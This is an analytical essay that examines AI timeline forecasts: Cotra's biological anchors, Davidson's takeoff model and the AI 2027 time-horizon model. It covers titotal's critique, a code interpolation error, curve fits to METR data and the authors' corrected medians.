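Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander calls the original date about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with current forecasts, since nobody has yet trained a transformative model. The inputs to Cotra's estimate are easier to check than the date.

Cotra's figure for spending in 2025 was of the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released that year. If that was close to the most anyone spent, her figure was 2.5 times too high, which shifts the date in the example by only about a year. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, made predictions that let the organisers infer some of the same inputs. A version of Cotra's spreadsheet with slower assumptions like theirs puts spending in 2025 at just $35 million. According to *XPT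 forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters' views on hardware prices, spending and algorithms changed the model's output substantially, even with Cotra's computing requirements unchanged.

Cotra did much worse on algorithms. She wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she relied mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained leading image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra also used a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas of computing.

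| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Integer-programming software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Six areas of computing (Grace) | 13–36 months | 1.3–1.9 times |
| Cotra's forecast | 24–36 months | 1.3–1.4 times |
| Epoch AI's later figure | about 8 months | 3.0 times |
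| *Compute Slowdowns* paper | about 7 months | 3.5 times |

The last row comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which bases its estimate on the relation between training compute and the length of tasks that two model families can complete. Its result agrees with earlier work by Ho and colleagues.

Cotra deliberately forecast slower progress than her evidence suggested. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on an image-recognition score but cannot measure progress towards a model that nobody has built, and that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would reasonably adjust in the other direction. Using the 16-month halving time in the worked example from 2025 onwards gives 2039, and tripling each year gives 2034. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about four years of the nine-year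 difference, and the rest comes from image recognition being a poor guide to the systems that mattered.

There may be no single correct rate to use instead. Alexander reports that later research found the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks show slower progress because researchers have already found most of the improvements. A forecaster still has to judge which of today's measurements will apply to a transformative model.

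Alexander treats this one parameter as the main reason the forecast failed. He relies on a comparison John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data, in which physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and total effective compute (physical computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor of 10.7. Alexander mistakenly gives 3.6 as the total growth Cotra expected. Crox puts the older forecasts at about 2.5, which matches the 2.46 in the example. Correcting only the growth of physical computation moves the example from 2043 to 2035, almost as far as correcting only the algorithms, so by this measure the forecast had two large errors. Correcting both gives 2032.

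It is less certain, however, that Cotra was wrong about physical computation. She expected training runs to grow quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Crox's figures draw largely on data from 2020 to 2025, before her slower rate applies, along with companies' plans for the next few years. He doubts that the pace can last much beyond 2030, when a developer would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train the next generation. If spending slows, Cotra will have correctly predicted the slowdown but not its timing.

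Alexander also thinks recent results have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not transformative. This confuses two kinds of horizon. The tests he cites, by the research organisation METR, measure the length of the tasks a trained system can complete, whereas Cotra's H measures how much experience the system needs before it gets useful feedback during training. She allowed for skills learned over short horizons carrying over to longer tasks. If anything, it is evidence for the short-horizon anchor that models trained mostly on predicting the next word can now do hours of work.

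### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's projections do not speed up as AI becomes useful for AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that adds this feedback. It tracks effective compute and converts it into the share of tasks that AI could do. In his central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes another factor of 10,000. AI that can do part of the research improves algorithms and chips faster, and its usefulness attracts more investment, so the move from 20% to all tasks takes less time than it would without the feedback. According to Alexander, adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Others give Davidson's date as about 2040.

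The AI Futures Project has cited this model in defence of its own AI 2027 timelines model, as an example of how normal large corrections are. It says correcting some of Davidson's key parameters moves his median from about 2040 to about 2030. This matches the results Crox reached in stages.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
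| With a new estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |
| Average over scenarios in which growth slows after 2025 | 2030 |

Only the change to the growth rates is based on measurements. For the other change, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's curve then implied that full automation would take 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, 5,000 times less than the original 10³⁶. Crox supports the 2.5% with tests in which AI systems matched a good researcher working for about half an hour, but he admits that the figure is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He finds that the final date changes fairly little within that range. Even so, this judgement alone moves the date further than all of Epoch AI's measurements do. Alexander leaves it out when he says that Crox got 2030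 by recalculating the model with Epoch AI's numbers.

Crox's central scenario also includes intermediate predictions that AI will be able to automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. The dates are soon enough to make these predictions useful, but testing them requires agreement on how to count research tasks and what it means to automate one. Crox gives no resolution criteria, so someone who puts today's share at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% could both claim the evidence supports them.

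Some critics had noticed early how much the forecast depended on the growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the computing requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and added almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image recognition.

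In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra gave the halving times of computing prices and algorithmic needs as single numbers, while spreading the computing requirement over more than 20 orders of magnitude. She did publish aggressive and conservative versions and a spreadsheet for readers to try their own values, but the headline probabilities came from her best guesses. Those probabilities gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. In the worked example, even with the requirement fixed, the date ranges from 2032 to 2043 depending on whether effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 or 2.5 a year.

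## The AI 2027 model: a growth curve that reaches infinity

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative model would need, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors started from something researchers had already measured in AI systems. In their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and has a superintelligent AI about a year later. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain why they thought early 2027 was plausible in *Timelines Forecast*, an appendix to the scenario.

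AI 2027 forecasts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies of the AI for every research engineer on its staff using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

The simpler of their two methods, time-horizon extension, projects the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland put more weight on the other method, which starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds estimates for the skills the benchmark doesn't test. But that method uses the same growth curves for part of its forecast, so a fault in the curves affects both methods.

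### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimated it by giving AI systems tasks that people had been timed doing. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, was 15 minutes.

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic projected this figure forwards until it reached the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median estimate of that level was a month and a half, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best people were timed doing them, but that METR's tasks and its way of timing people required a much higher level.

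These lengths are in working time, at 2,000 hours per year. A month and a half is 250 hours, a thousand times 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double about ten times to grow from 15 minutes to a month and a half. Growing from 15 minutes to ten years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16.3 doublings.

The forecasters put the first doubling at 4.5 months. METR's data gave about 7 months for 2019–2025 as a whole and about 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and 4.5 was a compromise between the long trend and the faster recent one. They did not know whether later doublings would take as long as the first, so they divided their probability among three curves. Applying each rule to the median inputs gives these times:

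| Curve | Each doubling takes | Weight (Lifland, Jurkovic) | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | as long as the last | 45%, 50% | 45 months | 73 months |
| Superexponential | 10% less time | 45%, 40% | 29 months | 37 months |
| Subexponential | 10% more time | 10%, 10% | 72 months | 168 months |

The simulation repeats this calculation thousands of times, picking inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also lets progress speed up as AI helps with research. The times in the table and the other figures below leave all of this out. The research speed-up brings the dates forward whichever curve applies, so even the runs called exponential grow faster than exponentially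 in calendar time.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic described the superexponential curve in one sentence and gave no formula. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal worked out the formula and found that the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total for n doublings is a geometric series:

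4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months without ever passing it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, which from April 2025 means by January 2029. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. After 20 months the horizon is 12 hours, after 30 it is about two working months, after 40 about 240 working years, and after 44 more than nine million working years. After month 45 the term in brackets is negative, so the formula's result is not a real number. titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

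A curve that reaches infinity is not necessarily wrong. Many useful formulas fail outside the range they were made for, and the simulation stops using this one once the horizon reaches the threshold. titotal accepted that defence in principle but wanted strong evidence for choosing a curve that behaves so oddly.

The more serious problem is how little the other inputs matter. In general, the curve reaches infinity after

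first doubling time / (1 − factor)

where the factor is 0.9 in this case. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold appears in the expression. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, yet on this curve the horizon gets there less than eight months later, compared with 28 months later under exponential growth. Raising Lifland's threshold another millionfold, to ten million years, would add only seven months.

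The starting point makes just as little difference. Suppose the best AI of early 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. It would need about 36 extra doublings to get to 15 minutes. If each doubling took 4.5 months, these would add more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, they delay reaching Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months, from month 29 to just before month 45.

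A Reddit user ran the full simulation from a starting point of 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date was 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The median could move by years because more than half the runs are exponential or subexponential, and those depend on the starting point. But the superexponential runs usually finish first, so they largely determine the probability of an early arrival. They reach infinity 25 to 90 months after the start if the first doubling takes between 2.5 and 9 months, the forecasters' 80% range. Much of the high probability of a superhuman coder by 2027 or 2028 came from the decision to give the superexponential curve 40 to 45% of the weight, though a reader could easily take that probability as a finding about how far AI still had to go.

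### The reasons given in April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for expecting doublings to get faster, but none for the figure of 10%. Lifland later told AXRP that he had chosen it because it "seems roughly reasonable". The original model also used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, without a range to reflect uncertainty. When Lifland added that uncertainty in May 2025, the median date moved by only a month, so the choice of 10% as the central value matters more than the missing range.

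The forecasters' main conceptual reason for expecting doublings to speed up was that longer tasks may add fewer new skills. They thought that, for people, going from one-day to two-day tasks is a bigger step than going from one-month to two-month tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the later doubling takes about 63% as long as the earlier one, because a working month is 4.4 doublings longer than a working day. Lifland and Jurkovic warned that the pattern might not carry over to AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

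titotal doubted that it held even for people. An amateur might finish a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs somebody with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones, which could make each step up harder for them. titotal wanted a measurement of how difficulty changes with length. Neither side had one.

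The empirical reason was that the doubling time had recently fallen from 7 months to 3.5, though the forecasters said this was based on few data points. titotal replied that faster recent growth is weak evidence for a curve that keeps getting faster. AI companies had recently begun training their models to work through long tasks, which could have caused a one-off jump or a lasting move to a faster but still exponential trend. Peter Johnson, another critic, added that the simulation already includes a separate speed-up from AI-assisted research. If that speed-up explains the recent data, using the same data to support a superexponential curve counts them twice.

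The forecasters also argued in a footnote that allowing for the shrinking delay between training and release would make growth look more superexponential, but titotal showed that it makes recent growth look slower. OpenAI reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, while xAI released Grok 3 only a month after the equivalent stage. The two releases were 23 months apart, but the ends of training were 29 months apart, so the same improvement took longer than the release dates suggest.

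The remaining reason was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. Only this reason supports a curve that reaches infinity, and in April the forecasters said they were unsure about it. titotal did not accept it. An AI that could reliably do tasks that take a person a thousand years would already be extraordinarily powerful, and an infinite horizon, taken literally, seems to require tasks that take people forever.

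### What an infinite horizon would mean

In its late 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project withdraws the argument from release dates and calls the rest of its original reasoning underdeveloped. It also agrees that the recent speed-up is not strong evidence. This mostly removes Johnson's worry about double counting, but it leaves only conceptual arguments for the curve. The group still concludes that 45% was too little weight for superexponential growth. By his 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland gave it about 90%.

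Their answer on infinity depends on how one measures the length of a task. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, an infinite horizon sounds absurd, because some problems will be too hard for any AI. The authors instead measure length relative to humans, as the time that successful people take. They also require the AI to work at least as quickly as a typical human specialist and to use no more than a fair share of the company's computing power.

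Suppose an AI completes 99% of one-minute tasks and 90% of year-long tasks, and its success rate never falls below 85% however long the task. Its 80% horizon is then infinite, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 80%. The AI still fails sometimes, and there may be problems that neither it nor any person can solve. An infinite horizon therefore doesn't require anyone to imagine an infinitely long task, which answers titotal's literal objection.

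Whether an advanced AI's success rate would really level off is another question. The authors imagine human programmers working 100 times as fast. If a programmer always performs the same way, the faster version finishes everything in time and has an infinite horizon. If luck plays a part, the faster programmer can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

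1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

which is above 80% as long as p is at least about 1.6%. With a million attempts, p need only be about 1.6 in a million. The authors think it substantially more likely than not that a superintelligent AI's success rate would stay above 80% at every length, though they don't rule out the alternative.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmer can recognise a success. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, but much less so for a year of research whose value is disputed. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that growth in the 50% horizon is already well into a superexponential phase for software tasks that are easy to check, because an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can continue indefinitely.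 On many other tasks, AI systems have poor judgement and trouble recognising their errors. If that is right, the curve may apply to the easily checked part of a programmer's job long before it applies to the whole job.

Exponential growth eventually reaches any finite horizon but never an infinite one. So if somebody builds an AI with an infinite horizon using a finite amount of effective compute, growth must have become faster than exponential at some point. This follows from the premises, but it doesn't show when the change happens. AI 2027 acknowledges that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, but considers such a sudden change unlikely.

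The forecast only needs AI to reach a finite threshold, which Lifland set at ten-year tasks. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog calculated that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does ten years of it in total, and argued that 80% reliability on tasks of that length would already be superhuman. An exponential curve can reach that level too, but later, so the forecast depends on growth speeding up well before then. An argument about what happens in the limit gives little support for assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 15-minute tasks.

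### When would doublings start to get easier?

The authors' other argument gives a stronger reason to expect growth to speed up before the limit. A person finishing a months-long project has to divide it into parts, make and revise plans, choose promising directions, and notice and correct mistakes. The authors call these long-horizon agency skills. People use them repeatedly within a project and carry them to the next, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge.

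Doubling task length from one minute to two may therefore require learning many unrelated things, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires getting somewhat better at the same general skills. Since one improvement helps with many long tasks, the authors expect later doublings to need less additional computation and algorithmic progress. Lifland told AXRP that he had found it hard to state this argument rigorously.

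This argument is better than the one in the April appendix because it describes a mechanism, but it answers only part of titotal's objection. Once an AI has the shared skills, it could find long tasks easier to master. But those skills may still be hard to learn from training data with few complete year-long projects, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of how hard.

Lifland checked the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how difficult various doublings would be relative to one another, without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. He expected growth to become substantially superexponential at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Compared with his estimates, the formula speeds up too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The authors tried other functions but found none that was as simple and fitted better, so they kept the original form.

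The difference is large. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches one working week, and the 10% rule applies only after that.

| Curve | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% rule from 15 minutes | 29 months | 37 months |
| 10% rule from one week | 44 months | 60 months |
| Exponential throughout | 45 months | 73 months |

The delayed curve reaches Jurkovic's threshold at almost the same time as ordinary exponential growth. It reaches Lifland's about a year earlier than exponential growth does, while the original curve reaches it three years earlier. A steeper rule after one week would bring the date further forward. Lifland's own estimates therefore support giving superexponential growth more weight in the long run, but they weaken the case for the original curve in the range that mattered most to a 2027 forecast.

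He had already moved in that direction in May 2025. The revised model gave a lower chance of superexponential growth at the start and raised it as the horizon lengthened. Only a quarter of the runs were superexponential from the beginning, and this change alone delayed the time-horizon method's median forecast by five months.

The December 2025 replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses a range of factors, and Lifland's median is 0.92. It measures doublings in effective compute instead of months because Lifland expects growth in computing and research staff to slow if AI doesn't automate much of the work. Putting 0.92 into the old formula moves the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 56, and increases the time for ten doublings from 29 months to 32. The new model gives later dates than the old one despite putting more weight on superexponential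 growth, in significant part because it assumes smaller research speed-ups before AI fully automates coding.

### What the nanosecond test changes

The authors also respond to the test that starts at 15 nanoseconds. They say it lowers the starting horizon but wrongly keeps the doubling time fixed. In their view, the doubling time depends on what AI can already do, so if it is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, it should be much longer for a far less capable AI. Lowering the starting horizon should shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is again 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

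The effect is enormous. Working backwards from 15 minutes, each earlier doubling takes 1/0.9 times as long as the one after it. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds then takes about 16 years, and the whole climb to 15 minutes takes about 160 years instead of adding 15 months. (In May 2025 Lifland had suggested a different correction, that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth.)

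The reply succeeds against the nanosecond example. If the doubling time depends on capability, changing the starting horizon alone describes a world nobody believes in, and the strange result tells us little about the forecast for the real one. The reply does not help at the high end of the curve. The starting horizon and the first doubling time were both estimated from data, and with those values, raising the threshold from ten years to ten million years still adds only seven months. AI 2027 could argue that this is expected if general skills make very long tasks progressively easier. But then the arrival date depends mainly on how quickly doublings get easier, and AI 2027 has no measurement of that rate.

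Daniel Filan, AXRP's interviewer, asked Lifland whether somebody with other intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite point in 2045. Raising the factor only from 0.9 to 0.98 moves the old formula's infinite point to early 2044 and Jurkovic's threshold from month 29 to month 41. Lifland said forecasters can't avoid relying on intuition here until they find a trend that more of them agree how to extend. He named the method's two biggest limitations as the shape of the curve and the disagreement over what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

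His theory predicts something METR could observe. METR plots each AI's success rate against task length, and the rate falls from nearly 100% on tasks that take people seconds to nearly zero on very long ones. If AI systems are acquiring the general long-task skills that are supposed to bend the growth curve, this decline should be less steep for newer models. Lifland told AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. The skills could still appear at longer horizons, as he expects.

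## The AI 2027 model: code errors, fit to the past and the authors' reply

The growth curve is open to reasonable disagreement, but the AI 2027 code also contained a clear error that made the simulation speed up research too early on the way to a superhuman coder. In June 2025, titotal found signs of the error by running the model backwards, and the authors later corrected it.

### The interpolation error

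The doubling times in the previous section assume that research continues at its 2024 pace. The simulation also accounts for AI speeding up research. It measures progress in "2024-months", each the amount of progress made in a month at the 2024 pace. For each simulated day, it calculates the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI help than without it. It averages this multiplier with a fixed 1 for growth in computing power, which the model assumes AI does not speed up, and adds that many days of progress at the 2024 pace to the running total. The superhuman coder arrives when the total reaches the number of 2024-months that the growth curve requires.

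Lifland's median estimates put the multiplier at about 1.1 in early 2025 and at 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The code had to fill in the values between them. At the halfway point it used their geometric mean:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which is the speed-up itself, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

He thought doubling the speed-up was about equally hard from any starting point, so going from 10% faster to 20% faster should take as much progress as going from 100% faster to 200% faster. In the published code, research went from 10% faster to 120% faster when it should have gained far less in that time.

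Suppose the growth curve requires sixty 2024-months, roughly the median in the original model. These take about 31 calendar months under the published formula and about 39 under the intended one. When the authors reran the full simulation with only this correction, the median date for a superhuman coder moved nine months later.

titotal exposed the problem with a backcast, which uses the model's formulas to calculate what should already have happened. In the 60-month example, the published multiplier drops below 1 less than three months before the starting date. A multiplier below 1 means that AI tools were slowing researchers down, and the slowdown gets worse the further back the calculation goes. With Jurkovic's settings, titotal got an overall research speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which made progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the forecast's appendix,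 was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The intended formula never drops below 1, and its results are much closer to what the forecasters believed about the past. To check this, the authors asked six people how much each earlier AI system had sped up research, and collected their guesses before looking at the new backcast. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three people on a research programme with the group. The results fell roughly within the uncertainty of the guesses, which shows that the model now matches its makers' opinions but not that those opinions are right.

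In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with titotal about the mismatch but was less sure how much it mattered. He argued that an AI agent may be almost useless for research until it passes some threshold and then become useful very quickly, so a small speed-up so far does not rule out a large one soon. But he acknowledged that the AI 2027 model has no such threshold and needed reworking.

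### Two errors that cancelled out

titotal also ran the time-horizon curves backwards and compared them with METR's measurements of earlier systems. The exponential curve fitted fairly well and the superexponential curve fitted badly, which seemed to count against the authors' more controversial choice.

After the authors corrected the interpolation, the superexponential curve fitted much better, and the exponential curve missed the three earliest measurements by more than before. The exponential curve had looked good because two errors cancelled out. It doubles every 4.5 months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend of about seven months. But the false slowdown in past research brought it closer to the data, because 4.5 months of progress takes 7.5 months at a research speed of 0.6. The slowdown made the superexponential curve fit worse, because its doublings already take longer further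 back in time and the slowdown stretched them too far.

The authors call the new fit largely luck, because they had not run a backcast before publishing, and say they would have found the bug if they had. The fit is still some evidence for the model, since the curve was not adjusted to match the old data. But the evidence is weak, because the authors had taken the starting horizon and the first doubling time from the same METR data, and the older measurements are doubtful. METR's series joins three sets of tasks with different properties, and the authors find it hard to believe that GPT-3 really had an 80% horizon of two seconds.

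### The benchmark fit that the simulation never used

The forecast's other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering tasks in machine learning. That score is roughly the level of the best human expert. The method then uses the time-horizon calculation to estimate how much longer AI will need before it can do well-specified coding projects that take people about a month. Finally, the forecasters add the time they expect AI to need to acquire abilities that these tests leave out, such as working without clear feedback or with much larger codebases. titotal adds up the median estimates and gets roughly 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 for everything after it, before accounting for any speed-up in research.

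To date the first step, the appendix fits a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores. A logistic curve rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and levels off at a ceiling:

score = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets how steeply the curve rises, and m is the date when it reaches half the ceiling. Well before m, a curve with a high ceiling and a late m looks almost the same as one with a low ceiling and an early m. For example, two curves with ceilings of 2 and 1 might both start at a score of 0.02 and at first roughly double at each step. After three steps they have reached 0.15 and 0.14, a difference that noise in the scores could easily hide. The first curve passes 1.5 soon after the eighth step, while the second always stays below 1.

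When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling for RE-Bench, the result was close to the scores AI had already achieved. That would mean AI had almost stopped improving, which he didn't believe either. Lifland and Jurkovic instead assumed a ceiling of about 2, and reported that raising or lowering it by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year. Every value they tried was above 1.5, and the curve would never have reached the target with a ceiling of 1.4.

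The authors had grounds for rejecting the program's ceiling of about 0.5, because the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0 and some people had scored higher. Those results show that scores above 0.5 are possible, but concluding that AI systems will reach them takes a further judgement. thezvi thought the exact ceiling hardly mattered, because once AI passes the best human, the maximum score is just a fact about the benchmark. That is true if AI does pass the best human, but the calculation was supposed to estimate when that would happen.

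None of this affected the published forecast, because the code never used the fitted curve. Each forecaster typed in a range for the date when AI would reach 1.5.

| Source of the date | 80% interval for reaching 1.5 on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal at first called this a falsehood and said the appendix had left the forecasters' ranges out. He then found them in a table in the RE-Bench section, apologised and withdrew the word. He still thought readers would assume that the output of the fit went into the simulation, and that the authors should have made the substantial difference very clear. The authors agreed that they hadn't been fully clear. They pointed out that the appendix gave a reason for departing from the fit, which was that the first three months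 of 2025 had passed without a new record on the benchmark. They have since added a sentence saying that the curve informed their dates but was not their only basis.

It is normal for forecasters to adjust a fitted curve, and Lifland wanted to allow for more uncertainty than the fit did. But the reason the authors gave supports later dates, while Jurkovic's range begins and ends earlier than the fitted one. Readers could not tell from the appendix why he chose earlier dates. The authors now agree that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and they dropped it from their next model.

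### The graph that did not come from the model

The best-known graph of the forecast had a similar problem. The AI 2027 website showed METR's measurements with a curve rising steeply through them to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more engaging, shared versions of the graph when new AI systems came out. Alexander wrote that the latest results supported one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo said it was much too early to tell but that the data looked consistent with the prediction.

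Lifland had drawn the curve as a simplified version instead of taking it from a run of the simulation. Each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, rather than the model's 10%, as a rough allowance for AI speeding up research. He had planned to replace the curve with a real run but ran out of time before publication. The original graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, twice its measured horizon, and left out the two oldest systems.

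Months later the authors discovered that a coding error had produced a different curve from the one they intended. The program had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The published curve is at the edge of the range of simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It rises faster than those runs in 2025 and reaches about the same level by the start of 2027.

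The authors apologised, but they argue that the mistake made their case look weaker than it was. A typical run with the same end date had lower horizons in 2025, so the new AI systems would have been above its curve instead of on it. This is correct, but they also say that the results were only minor evidence, and mostly about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether the doublings were getting shorter. People who compared new results with the graph were not testing the AI 2027 model, though they believed they were.

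### Six stories from eleven measurements

Even if the curve had been drawn correctly, many others would have fit the past data about as well. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. In the first, each doubling of the time horizon took about 8% less time than the one before. In the second, the rate of doubling rose by a steady amount each year. The two looked almost identical over the past, but by 2030 the first reached an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

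He then wrote six short stories about the future of AI, each with a curve and an ad hoc explanation for any data the curve didn't fit. The dates below are when each curve reaches the time horizon that Jurkovic (1.5 months) or Lifland (ten years) thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the oldest data don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
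| AI 2027's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Recent progress is a last burst before horizons level off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. He wanted to show that somebody writing in mid-2025 could defend an arrival date within a year, in ten years or never, using the same measurements. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

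titotal counted at least nine adjustable numbers in the full time-horizon model and about five more in benchmarks-and-gaps, far too many for eleven data points. METR's researchers had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential for the same reason. The AI 2027 authors replied that they would have to account for things like AI-assisted research somehow, and that including them in the model lets readers see the assumptions. thezvi added that the authors had chosen many of these numbers without trying to match METR's data.

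He is right, and strictly speaking the model was not overfitted, since overfitting means adjusting a flexible curve until it follows the noise in the data. The AI 2027 model has a different weakness, which is that forecasters who set a dozen numbers by judgement can unknowingly arrive at the date they already believed in. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent. The model also changed the forecasters' minds, which is some evidence that it did more than restate their existing views. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in significant part because of it.

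New measurements can narrow the list. Starting from 15 minutes, a horizon that doubles every three and a half months reaches nearly nine hours after a year and a half, while one that doubles every seven months reaches an hour and a half. It takes much longer to distinguish fast growth at a steady rate from growth that keeps accelerating, because the curves stay close at first.

### How far the corrections moved the date

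Lifland and Kokotajlo replied to titotal in June 2025 that his criticisms would not significantly change their overall median. Lifland later added a note saying that they might. By the end of the year, the authors had corrected the faults that titotal and Peter Johnson had found, along with a few they had found themselves, and rerun the time-horizon model with Lifland's estimates.

| Version | Median date for a superhuman coder | Chance by the end of 2027 |
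|---|---|---|
| Published in April 2025 | August 2027 | about 55% |
| With all the corrections | November 2029 | about 30% |

Measured from April 2025, the median wait roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55. Correcting the interpolation error alone adds nine months. Most of the rest of the increase came from changes to modelling choices on which forecasters could disagree, such as a later start to superexponential growth. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a scheme for rewarding useful criticism.

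The authors say that corrections of this size are normal in AI forecasting, and mention a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. His median estimate of the computing cost of running transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, which Kokotajlo thought was far too high. Such examples show that the field is immature, which is a reason to trust all of its models less, including this one. The authors' stronger argument is that the corrected model still supports their main claim. They had called 2027 a plausible year, and something with a 30% chance is plausible. But the corrected model no longer makes arrival by the end of 2027 more likely than not, as the published one did.

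Lifland's own forecast held up better than his model's. He had put his overall median at 2030, later than either method's output, because he expected unknown mistakes and omissions to delay the date more often than bring it forward.

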